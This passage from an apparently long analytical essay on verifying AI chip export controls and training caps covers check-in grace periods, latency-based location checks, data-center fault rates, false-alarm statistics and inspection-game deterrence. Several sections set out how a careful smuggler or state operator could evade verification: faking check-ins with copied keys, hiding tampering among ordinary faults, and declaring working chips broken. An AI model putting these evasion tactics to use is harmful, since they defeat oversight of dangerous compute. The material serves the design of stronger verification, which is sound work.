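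| Power use that doesn't match the declared work | Hidden work or false logs | Inefficient software, or a faulty meter |

A reply that is too fast is unusually strong evidence, because congestion can't speed up a reply. Suppose a chip declared to be in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Hong Kong within 2 milliseconds. Whatever replied is within 300 kilometres of Hong Kong, while a reply from Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds. But a careful smuggler would delay the reply, so the test mainly catches mistakes.

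Two devices checking in from different places with the same chip identity are strong evidence of tampering, but a verifier will see this only if the smuggler makes a mistake. A careful smuggler who has copied a chip's key into a device in an approved country would let only that device respond and keep the real chip off the network. The verifier would then need another way to detect the real chip.

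Sometimes such evidence turns up by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs through unprotected monitoring pages at internet addresses in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, they included 32 B300s, an advanced model whose export to China is tightly restricted. The pages showed each GPU's unique identifier. A regulator could compare those identifiers with its check-in records, and if one belonged to a chip still checking in from Malaysia, it would have good reason to inspect. Lava cautioned that the addresses don't prove where the hardware is, because the owner could be routing traffic through China from elsewhere, an ambiguity that delay checks are meant to remove.

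A verifier can learn more from power use by combining it with other signals. Suppose 10,000 chips stop checking in and the operator blames a power failure. If each chip can draw 1,200 watts, like NVIDIA's B200, the site's consumption should fall by up to 12 megawatts. If it doesn't fall at all, the chips are probably still running. A meter could easily detect a 12-megawatt drop at a site that normally draws 120 megawatts, but it might miss a few hundred chips doing undeclared work.

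Operators already record each GPU's power use, and the Center for AI Safety, in a defence of the Chip Security Act, says that patterns in these records could reveal when a company trains its models. However, Fleet Intelligence collects its power readings through software on the owner's server, so a verifier that distrusted the owner would want its own meter on the supply cable.

### Setting a grace period

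A grace period is how long a chip may go without checking in before the verifier treats the absence as a possible violation. Lengthening it reduces the number of alerts about honest operators but gives a dishonest operator more time before an alert.

Suppose 100,000 untampered chips should each check in once a day, and each check-in has an independent 1 percent chance of being missed. If the verifier raises an alert after a single miss, it will raise about 1,000 alerts a day. Requiring two misses in a row reduces this to about ten a day, and requiring three reduces it to about one every ten days. The number of new alerts a day is roughly *Nu*^*k*, where *N* is the number of chips, *u* is the chance of a miss, and *k* is the number of consecutive misses that triggers an alert.

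Real failures cause correlated missed check-ins. A severed cable can stop every chip in a building from checking in for days, so the verifier can treat simultaneous misses from one building as a single event. A broken chip may be away for repair for weeks, so the verifier can let operators report repairs in advance, and inspectors can ask for the broken chip.

The harm from waiting depends on the breakout window. In the earlier example, an operator altered the firmware of 100,000 chips in a day and needed 30 days in total to finish a training run of 10^26 operations. Analysis and response took 21 days, leaving nine. A three-day grace period would cut that to six days for inspectors to reach the site and collect evidence. Under an export control, a smuggled chip could be running in China before the three days were over, so the alert would mainly help investigators find out who shipped it.

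Under a cap on training, it makes more sense to let the grace period depend on how many chips are silent. One missing chip can't do much in a month, but 100,000 of them can do a great deal in a day. Suppose the rule forbids runs above *H* operations, each chip performs *a* operations a day, and the verifier is willing to lose sight of at most a fraction *φ* of a forbidden run. If *S* chips go silent together, the grace period in days should be no longer than

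*φH* / (*aS*).

The limits below assume an *H* of 10^25 operations, a *φ* of one-tenth, and the chip speed from the previous section (3.46 × 10^19 operations a day).

| Chips silent together | Longest grace period |
|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

The first figure is far too long for a verifier that also wants to notice stolen chips, so the verifier would limit each period without check-ins to perhaps two weeks. It would also have to add up these periods over time. Otherwise an operator could disconnect its chips ten times, stay just under the limit each time, and complete nearly the whole forbidden run offline.

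A grace period measured in days won't reveal an operator who removes each chip for two hours, alters it and puts it back, but the pattern of missed check-ins across the whole site might. Fifty laboratory benches working at that speed would handle 600 chips a day. If the verifier challenges each chip once a day at a random time, a chip that is offline for two hours has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the challenge, so the work would cause about 50 extra misses a day. That is hard to notice among the usual 1,000, but altering 10,000 chips would take about 17 days and cause about 850 extra misses. If ordinary misses were independent, their total over 17 days would typically vary by only about 130. Real misses come in clusters and vary more, so the excess would justify a closer look but not an accusation. Extra misses that moved steadily from one rack to the next would be more suspicious.

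### Clean reports from a capable owner

Since 2025, researchers have published physical attacks that undermined attestation on commercial hardware. An owner with enough skill and access may therefore be able to get a valid-looking attestation from a chip whose safeguards no longer work. Location checks that rely on the same keys have the same weakness.

How much a verifier learns from a clean attestation report depends on how likely a cheating operator is to produce one. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an operator has altered its chips, and that honest operators pass attestation 99 percent of the time. If a cheating operator would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the verifier's estimate from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If a cheating operator with a state laboratory's help would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 4.8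 percent.

Remote signals, such as failed attestations and missed check-ins, are probably much more useful against ordinary smugglers than against states. A smuggler who trades in sealed servers may lack the equipment or patience to attack each chip's key. If the smuggler disconnects the chips instead, the regulator at least learns which ones have stopped reporting. A state that wants to remain in an agreement while breaking it has a strong reason to keep its chips reporting on time.

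The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could make stolen keys less useful. In small tests, they re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but a working system would have to tell apart millions of chips and still recognise each one after years of heat and wear. A fingerprint would confirm which chip had replied, but wouldn't by itself show that the chip was running approved firmware.

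### Using signals and inspections together

Defenders of remote signals can reply that no one has to rely on the signals alone. The signals cover every connected chip all the time, which inspectors can't do, and inspectors can check whether the signals are accurate.

To run this test, inspectors pick chips at random from those with clean records. They find each one, challenge it over their own cable, examine it for damage, and compare the results with its remote reports. If 299 chips all match, and the inspectors would have recognised any false report, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the clean reports are false. A single mismatch would cast doubt on other chips too. For example, if a chip has been checking in every day but its slot in the rack is empty, someone knows how to fake check-ins, and the verifier should doubt every chip of the same model.

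Signals also help the verifier decide where to send its inspectors. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Even a country-level location would let it set aside the chips that very likely haven't been smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that an early warning would help a small agency direct its limited resources. Signals can serve this purpose even if they aren't secure against a state, as long as they guide inspectors better than picking sites blindly.

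The verifier should also inspect sites without anomalies, because otherwise an operator with a reliable way of faking reports would never receive a visit. Suppose a treaty allows 18 visits a year to 100 sites, as in the earlier example, and the verifier reserves half of them for anomalies. Each site that looks clean then has a 9 percent chance of a random visit, compared with 18 percent if all the visits were random. The operator might also disconnect some chips at an innocent site to use up the nine visits reserved for anomalies. A treaty could prevent this by not counting visits triggered by an anomaly toward the quota, or by requiring the operator to send in the chips that stopped reporting at its own expense.

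## False alarms and ordinary hardware faults

Chips in large data centers fail, restart and go offline every day without anyone tampering with them. A verifier that treats each of these events as a violation will accuse honest operators, but if it ignores them, dishonest operators can pass off tampering as an ordinary fault. The verifier therefore needs to know how many innocent events to expect before it sets its alarms.

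### Faults per day in a large data center

The best-known figures on hardware faults come from Meta's training of its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned for work such as firmware upgrades. About 78 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The hardware causes included 148 faulty GPUs, 72 failures of the GPUs' main memory, and 35 faults in network switches or cables. (The paper gives the faulty GPUs as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent.) At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day.

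Newer estimates vary. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, and estimated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes.

| Basis of the estimate | Interruptions a day with 100,000 chips |
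|---|---|
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server | 29 |
| Llama 3 training | 47 |
| One failure every 30 minutes | 48 |
| One failure every 18 minutes | 80 |

The range comes to roughly 900 to 2,400 interruptions a month, most of which don't involve a broken chip. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand NVIDIA V100s for a year and counted 58 incidents, of which only eight required a new part: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The supercomputing center mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45 percent of its accelerators a year, which would be 450 a year at a site with 100,000. Some fleets have much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month.

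New equipment is also less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that in a cluster of early-life hardware, the share of accelerators available for work rose from 86.3 to 98.3 percent over several months. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same improvement would cut the number out of service from 13,700 to 1,700. A verifier who bases expectations on an older site could easily mistake a new site's early problems for tampering.

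Some faults produce wrong results without any error message. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's data centers that about 1 in 1,000 chips has manufacturing defects that cause such silent errors, which would be about 100 chips at a site with 100,000. A typical defective accelerator in their tests gave a wrong output about once in every 1,090 hours of checking, so 100 of them might give two a day. Google estimated one silent error every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

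Silent errors matter if the verifier re-runs samples of the operator's work, as Cankaya proposes, because an honest operator's wrong output won't match the re-run. Baker and colleagues expect hardware errors to be very rare. They cite studies that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, or one every two weeks across 100,000 devices. But those studies counted one-off errors, whereas Google's defective chips produce errors repeatedly. An honest operator could try to clear itself by reproducing the error on the same chip, but even a defective chip may not repeat its error.

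### How much a single alarm reveals

Suppose each untampered chip has a 0.1 percent chance of setting off a tamper alarm in a given month, and each altered chip has a 90 percent chance. If *D* of the site's *N* chips are altered, *d* is the chance that an altered chip sets off an alarm, and *α* is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*dD* / [*dD* + *α*(*N* − *D*)].

A site with 100,000 chips will have about 100 false alarms a month. The likelihood that any given alarm indicates real tampering therefore depends on how much tampering there is.

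| Altered chips | Total alarms | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.9 percent |
| 10 | 109 | 8 percent |
| 100 | 190 | 47 percent |
| 1,000 | 999 | 90 percent |

A verifier that accused the operator over a single alarm would be wrong more than half the time if 100 chips had been altered, and more than 99 percent of the time if only one had, even though the test correctly passes 99.9 percent of unaltered chips.

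The site's total is far more informative. If faults are independent, the monthly number of alarms at an untampered site will typically vary by about 10, the square root of the average of 100. A total of 190 is 90 above the average, or nine times the typical variation. The verifier could be almost certain that something had changed at the site, without knowing which alarms were real.

A verifier might investigate any site with more than 130 alarms in a month. With that threshold, it would mistakenly investigate an honest site about one month in 600 and would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing 56 altered chips. Random inspection would need about 5,200 checks to have the same chance of finding at least one of those 56. But the monthly total would not help detect a single altered chip, because the verifier could not distinguish 101 alarms from the usual 100.

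Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would be hard to achieve. If every interruption looked suspicious at first, the verifier would have to find innocent explanations for about nine-tenths of them, or more, to keep false alarms down to 100 a month.

### Faults that come in groups

A count of 190 alarms against an expected 100 is much weaker evidence of tampering if many chips fail for the same reason. Suppose every innocent alarm came from a fault that affected a whole rack of 72 chips. The site would still average 100 alarms a month, but they would come from only one or two faults. An honest site would have three or more faults, and therefore at least 216 alarms, about one month in six.

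Real faults often recur on the same machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to just seven machines. At another site, *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine whose GPUs disconnected three times in ten months. It is therefore fairly ordinary for the same server to stop responding repeatedly.

A software bug can cause faults across many devices. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a large data-center operator's experience with its own network card. About 60 percent of the repairs over ten months came from a startup bug and a problem with how the card worked with rack switches, which took engineers 6 to 10 weeks to identify and fix. If tamper alarms followed the same pattern, a site that normally had 100 a month would average 250 a month over ten months, even without any tampering.

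As with missed check-ins, the verifier can count simultaneous alarms with a common cause as one event. It can also compare alarms across sites, because a faulty firmware update should cause alarms for every operator that installs it, while tampering would probably cause more alarms only at the cheating operator's sites. But an operator that knew this could wait for a faulty update and tamper with its chips that week.

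### How a cheat can hide among faults

Honest operators often don't know why a machine failed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a system that removes a group of suspect machines when it can't quickly find the faulty one, because searching would leave many GPUs idle. Symptoms also often have more than one possible cause. Of 62 incidents in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the underlying hardware or software.

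Broken chips rarely get a full diagnosis. Mitra and colleagues estimate that Google replaces about 0.5 percent of its chips over their lifetime because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of the defective chips it detects back to their makers for detailed analysis. The makers can't reproduce the fault in 36 percent of those, and another 7 percent arrive damaged. At those rates, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 500 of them and might have laboratory reports on fewer than 50, with no fault found in about 18 of those. A dishonest operator could claim that its missing chips had failed and been replaced, which is how an honest operator would explain most of its own.

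An operator could remove working chips from the register by claiming they had failed. If a site normally replaces 450 chips a year, chance alone would make the number vary by about 21, so 45 extra would attract little notice. An operator with 100 such sites could divert 4,500 chips a year. The combined total should reveal the diversion, because 45,000 replacements would normally vary by only about 210. But the verifier would need to know the true failure rate to within a few percent, and published rates differ by far more than that. Diverting 4,500 chips would be a serious violation of an export control. It would matter less at first under a cap on training, since a year-long run the size of Grok 4's would take about 16,000 H100s, but the diverted chips would add up over several years.

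Operators can also use repairs as an excuse for broken seals. If 14 percent of interruptions required a new part, as in *DumpsterCluster*, technicians would open between 120 and 330 trays a month at a site with 100,000 chips. Sometimes they only pull out a component and push it back in, which leaves no discarded part for an inspector to examine. *From ASIC to Fleet* reports that this solved the problem 63 percent of the time with the operator's own network card and 39 percent with a purchased one.

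A repair can also explain why a chip was offline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet in which every repaired machine has to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it returns to work, which is at least as long as the two hours assumed earlier for altering one chip. An operator could tamper with a chip during a genuine repair and blame the missed check-ins on testing.

### Retained parts, witnessed repairs and outside records

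The simplest remedy is the rule suggested earlier, that operators keep broken chips for inspectors to see. Sealed storage for 450 chips a year would take little space. If an operator has to return a chip to its maker for a refund, the maker could confirm to the verifier that it arrived. These checks should expose an operator that declares chips broken and sells them. They won't show whether the faults were real, because a laboratory may find nothing wrong with a chip that really did fail.

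Having inspectors or cameras watch repairs would deal with the broken seals. At the rates above, they would have to watch between 4 and 11 tray openings a day, plus the openings in which technicians only refit a part. One or two inspectors on site could probably manage that. The test before a machine returns to work would be a convenient time to check its firmware over the verifier's own cable and fit new numbered seals. Operators already accept the downtime for that test, so the extra cost might be small.

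The verifier also needs records that the operator can't rewrite. Operators could report each fault within a few hours, before they know which chips inspectors will choose. An operator that later invented faults to explain missing chips would then have no matching reports. The closest thing to an outside record today is probably the health readings that NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects. If a chip had looked healthy until it vanished, the verifier would have reason to ask for the chip itself. But a capable operator might fake a gradual failure, since it controls the server that sends the readings.

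### The attribution problem

Even with good records, the verifier will find some anomalies it can't explain. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. An output that doesn't match its re-run could come from an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory, or a mistake in the checking software. Operators have less reason to fear detection if they can blame such anomalies on malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

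Cankaya proposes that engineers test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The operator and verifier should also agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that always ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice. Cankaya does not specify what those investigations should involve because that is partly a political question.

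The testing seems achievable. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in training jobs, and their diagnostic software identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time. A verifier could similarly plant altered chips in a pilot data center and measure how often its alarms detect them. The results would cover only the kinds of tampering the verifier had thought to try.

Some investigations will probably end without a clear verdict. Google's suppliers have a strong incentive to find the fault in a returned chip, and engineers may work on one for months, but they often fail to find it. An agreement would therefore need a rule for anomalies that remain unexplained.

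### Agreed steps for an investigation

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous findings.

| Step | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides | The operator may lie |
| Focused investigation | The verifier takes more samples from the suspect site or interviews more of its staff | It takes time and money |
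| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more detail, and more people examine the operator's records and possibly its code | The operator may lose secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The operator switches off some or all of its AI computers | An innocent operator loses income |

They also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator can't assemble a large violation from several ambiguous ones.

At the site with 190 alarms, the verifier would first ask for fault records. If the records showed that a failed update in one rack had caused 72 alarms, the remaining 118 would be within or close to the normal range. If the records didn't explain the alarms, the verifier could test the 190 chips again by a different method. Suppose the second test also catches 90 percent of altered chips but wrongly flags 1 percent of untampered ones. It would flag about 81 altered chips and one untampered chip, so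 nearly every remaining alarm would be real. If the site had only one altered chip, however, a chip flagged by both tests would still have only a 45 percent chance of being altered.

The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A damaged memory component, for example, might make an untampered chip fail both tests.

Each step also takes time. In the earlier firmware example, a 30-day breakout window and a 14-day response leave 16 days for the alarm and all the steps that follow. An operator might use up those days by answering each request slowly, so the agreement should set a deadline for every step and allow a move to the next step when a deadline is missed.

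Some readers of Cankaya's draft doubted that an agreed procedure would be enough. The proposed system might use AI programs to judge whether work broke a rule, and these could raise many false alarms. A patient cheat could keep its violations few enough to blend in with the usual false alarms, and wait for the verifier to get used to dismissing alarms. This objection is strongest for rules that require judgement, such as a ban on using an approved model for deception, and weaker for a rule that the operator may run only listed models.

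Cankaya suggests agreeing on a budget for faults and treating any excess as suspicious. The budget partly protects the operator, because the verifier's equipment could leak information through deliberate faults. But a cheating operator could also use the budget to work out how much tampering would escape suspicion. If the limit is 100 alarms a month and ordinary faults cause only 90, tampering can set off another ten without exceeding the limit.

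The verifier could make this riskier by thoroughly investigating a random tenth of all alarms, even when the total is normal. If tampering caused ten of the 100 alarms each month, the verifier would have about a two-thirds chance of picking at least one of those ten in the first month and about a 96 percent chance over three months. Investigators would still have to recognise the tampering, and honest operators would have to put up with ten investigations a month.

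### Discrepancies in nuclear accounts

Nuclear inspectors also have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. Measurements of uranium and plutonium are never exact, so a facility's accounts may not balance even when nothing is missing. Inspectors can raise an alarm only when the shortfall is too large to be a likely measurement error. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 1.645 times their standard deviation gives a false alarm in 5 percent of cases where nothing is missing. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but allows a larger theft to go unnoticed.

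A 5 percent false-alarm rate might be tolerable for accounts that close once a year. If a chip verifier applied it every month to 100 data centers, it would have 60 site-level false alarms a year. The threshold of 130 chip alarms would reduce that to two a year if faults were independent.

According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a facility's physical inventory again, which the agency describes as "time consuming and costly". A new inventory would settle some questions more clearly for chips than for nuclear material, because chips have serial numbers and inspectors can count them exactly, so measurement error can't explain a missing one. But a count can't reveal which chips someone has altered. At Shavit's suggested pace of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, examining all 100,000 chips for tampering would take 100 inspectors a year.

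## When the chance of being caught deters tampering

Even if inspectors can't examine every chip, the risk of detection may be high enough to stop operators from tampering. Game theorists study how high that risk must be using *inspection games*, mathematical models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule and plans the violation carefully. According to Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir's *Inspection games* (2002), a survey of the field, this work began with arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance.

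### The deterrence threshold

Let compliance be worth 0 to the operator and an undetected violation be worth *G*. If the verifier detects the violation, the operator forfeits the gain and suffers a loss *L*. With a detection probability of *p*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which falls below zero once

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the gain *G* is 10 and the loss *L* is 90, cheating brings an expected loss once the probability of detection exceeds 10 percent. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. Gan's figure of 32 percent comes from the same formula, with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5.

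The threshold rises if governments often fail to punish the tampering that inspectors find. If punishment follows only one finding in five, the expected loss drops from 90 to 18. The threshold also rises if detection comes too late to take away the gain, for example because the operator has already copied the forbidden model. The condition then becomes *p* > *G*/*L*.

| Punishment | Threshold if detection takes away the gain | Threshold if the operator keeps the gain |
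|---|---|---|
| Follows every finding | 10 percent | 11 percent |
| Follows one finding in five | 36 percent | 56 percent |
| Follows one finding in ten | 53 percent | No detection rate deters |

In the last case the expected punishment of 9 is less than the gain of 10, so the operator would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Late detection changes the threshold a great deal when punishment is rare but hardly at all when it is reliable.

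The probability in the formula is the chance of detection, which is lower than the chance of an inspection. Inspectors who recognise only half of all tampering must inspect 20 percent of the time to reach the 10 percent threshold. If they recognise less than 10 percent of it, even constant inspection won't deter tampering. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, found that the operator's behaviour changes abruptly at this point in a game with a fixed number of inspections. The operator sometimes complies when inspectors miss slightly less than the critical share of violations, but always cheats at least once when they miss slightly more.

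Other violations bring in more the longer they go undetected, as when a smuggler rents out chips. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the operator gains *d* for each month before detection and incurs a penalty of *b* when detected. The operator then complies if the expected time to detection is shorter than *b*/*d* months. That time is five and a half months under the randomised plan for one visit a year described earlier, and six months if the visit is fixed at mid-year. The choice between the two plans therefore affects deterrence only when the penalty is worth between five and a half and six months of gains.

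### The penalty paradox

The verifier also has to choose whether to inspect, because inspections cost money. In the table below, an inspection costs the verifier 1 and always finds a violation if there is one. The verifier loses 50 if a violation goes undetected and 30 if it is detected, since even a detected violation damages the agreement.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
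| Verifier inspects | Operator 0, verifier −1 | Operator −90, verifier −31 |
| Verifier does not inspect | Operator 0, verifier 0 | Operator 10, verifier −50 |

If the verifier always inspected, the operator would comply. But inspecting a compliant operator wastes money, so the verifier would stop, and the operator would start cheating. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side acts at random, with probabilities such that the other can't gain by changing its behaviour. The verifier inspects 10 percent of the time, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the operator. The operator cheats 5 percent of the time, because at that rate the verifier breaks even on an inspection that costs 1 and saves 20 when it finds a violation.

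If the operator's loss rises from 90 to 190, the verifier needs to inspect only 5 percent of the time to keep the operator indifferent. But the operator still cheats 5 percent of the time, because that rate depends only on the verifier's costs and benefits. The heavier penalty halves the number of inspections without reducing cheating, so a larger share of violations goes undetected. Cheating would fall only if inspections became cheaper or findings became more valuable to the verifier. Halving the cost of an inspection, for instance, would cut the cheating rate to 2.5 percent.

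The paradox can arise wherever an inspector decides whether checking is worthwhile. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds it in the training of language models, where heavier penalties for wrong answers give an automated auditor less incentive to check them. The paper's method repeatedly adjusts the rewards of both the model and the auditor, which reduced coding hallucinations by up to 52 percent in tests on a small model. Governments could hardly renegotiate penalties that often, so a treaty needs another remedy.

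### Committing to an inspection rate

In 1966, the mathematician Michael Maschler proposed that the inspector announce an inspection rate in advance and stick to it, an approach now called *inspector leadership*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof that this helps the inspector in games like the one above.

If the verifier commits to inspecting 11 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1 to the operator, so the operator complies. The verifier's average cost falls from 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium to 0.11, the cost of the inspections alone. Heavier penalties also become useful again. If the operator lost 190 when caught, a committed verifier could deter cheating by inspecting slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

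A promise to inspect at an announced rate is hard to keep. When an operator has complied for years, every inspection looks like a waste, and a legislature may cut the budget. The announcement won't deter an operator that expects this. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix how often inspections happen and use a public randomising device, so that everyone can check that the inspector keeps to the agreed odds.

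For governed chips, the verifier would have to prove its inspection rate without revealing the dates of its surprise visits. It could publish a hash of its randomly drawn schedule at the start of the year and reveal the schedule at the end. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* notes that New York subway passengers face random bag searches, an everyday example of a known policy with uncertain timing.

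The paradox also matters less for an agency with a fixed budget, which gains nothing by skipping inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have the IAEA in mind, leave inspection costs out of the inspector's payoffs for this reason. In many of their models, the best plan for catching a determined cheat as early as possible also deters cheating whenever the penalty is large enough. The inspector can follow that plan without knowing exactly how much the operator stands to gain or lose.

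### A fixed quota of visits

Committing to a number of visits is weaker than committing to a rate. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed such quotas in 1962. In his game, an inspector has *m* inspections to spread over *n* periods, and the operator, who can count the visits so far, can violate the rule once. An inspection exposes the violation only if both happen in the same period. This fits an attack whose traces the operator can erase, such as a temporary firmware change.

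Von Stengel's solution uses the ratio *b* = *L*/*G* and the sum

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *m*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods from *n*. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*). If the inspector has committed to this plan, the operator complies as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it cheats in safety. The chance that they run out before the last period is

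C(*n* − 1, *m*)/*s*(*n*, *m*).

For a year of 12 monthly periods and a loss nine times the gain, the formula gives these results:

| Inspections allowed in the year | Chance that the operator gets a safe month to cheat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52 percent |
| 2 | 22 percent |
| 3 | 7 percent |
| 4 | 1.4 percent |

An inspector with one inspection a year saves it for December almost half the time, because after an earlier inspection the operator could tamper for the rest of the year without facing another.

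A fixed monthly inspection probability deters cheating better and requires fewer visits. If the verifier inspects with a probability of slightly more than 10 percent each month, whatever happened in earlier months, the operator never gains by cheating. This averages about 1.2 visits a year. The drawback is that the number of visits varies from year to year. About 28 percent of years would have no visits, which the verifier might find hard to defend to its own government. About one year in 40 would have four or more, which the operator would have to accept.

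### A challenge from finite populations

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, dispute the conclusion that heavier penalties don't reduce cheating. They replace the two calculating players with a population of citizens, who may commit crimes, and a population of inspectors, who may inspect. People copy others who are doing better instead of working out an equilibrium.

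The main simulations have 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half the citizens commit crimes and half the inspectors inspect. At each step, the program picks two citizens and two inspectors at random and pairs each citizen with an inspector. If the second citizen did better than the first, the first may copy the second's behaviour, with a probability that grows with the difference in their payoffs. The inspectors learn in the same way. Each simulation continues until everyone in each group behaves alike. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for every setting.

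In an infinite population, crime would rise and fall in cycles, and its average would match the mixed equilibrium whatever the penalty. In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycles. A very heavy penalty brings crime so close to zero at the low point of a cycle that chance can easily eliminate it. Crime also tends to die out when the penalty is barely larger than the gain from crime, because inspections then become so common that all inspectors can end up inspecting by chance. Crime is most likely to take over when the penalty is between these two levels.

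The penalty again stops mattering when there are extremely few inspectors per citizen. The outcome then depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime starts out rare, inspectors soon give up inspecting, and crime spreads to everyone.

These results are weak evidence about states. In the simulations, people only copy one another, so once the last criminal reforms, nobody can commit a crime again, but a government can decide to tamper with its chips even if no other government is doing so. A treaty would also have only a few operators and perhaps one verifier, so there would be no large population to learn from. The model might describe smugglers better, since there are many of them and they can copy methods that work.

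### Unknown gains and different states

All these thresholds depend on numbers the verifier can only guess. If the gain is between 5 and 20 and the loss is between 30 and 90, the threshold could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent, so a cautious verifier would have to aim for a 40 percent chance of catching tampering.

The chance of detection needed to deter tampering also varies between operators. A state with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90 needs a 10 percent chance, while one with a gain of 30 and a loss of 30 needs 50 percent. If the verifier gave both a 30 percent chance, it would spend three times as much as necessary on the first and fail to deter the second. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) examines how to divide inspections rationally among states that differ in this way. But a treaty that inspects some members more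 than others because of their presumed motives may be hard to negotiate. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that when IAEA administrators wanted to apply a single technical standard to states with different incentives, the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

Compliance may also be worth less than zero. A government that believes it is losing an AI race might value continued compliance at −40. If it would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 90 if caught, it would cheat unless the chance of detection exceeded 50 percent. False accusations also make compliance less attractive. If an honest operator has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm that results in a loss of 40, compliance is worth −2, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 10 to 12 percent.

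### Overconfident leaders and protected officials

Deterrence depends on how likely an operator thinks it is to be caught. If its engineers have rehearsed an attack on a replica and think the attack is half as likely to be detected as it really is, the verifier has to double the true detection rate to deter the operator as much. Shavit and MIRI suggest keeping some detection methods secret, but while a secret test may catch a cheat, it can't deter one who doesn't suspect that it exists. The verifier could announce how often its tests find planted tampering without explaining how they work.

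The person who decides to cheat may not bear the full loss. An official might enjoy all of the gain but suffer only a fifth of the loss, because sanctions would mostly hurt the rest of the country. For that official the loss is 18 and the threshold is 36 percent, the same as if governments punished one finding in five. Leaders who expect to leave office before inspectors find anything have even less to fear.

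A smuggler who works through a shell company that owns almost nothing can be hard to deter, even though a court can fine companies and a chipmaker can refuse to supply them. If the owners stay hidden and lose only 1 when the company collapses, a gain of 10 raises the chance of being caught needed to deter them to 91 percent. Penalties would have to reach the owners, or the chipmaker and server manufacturer would need a reason to check their customers more carefully.

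Bribery can make heavier penalties counterproductive. Spengler (2014), in a doctoral thesis on corruption, added a corruptible official to the inspection game. In one of the models, higher penalties for the official's corrupt client made corruption more likely in the mixed equilibrium. The result depends on the inspector being free to inspect less often, so committing the inspector to a fixed rate might prevent it.

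### Certainty or severity

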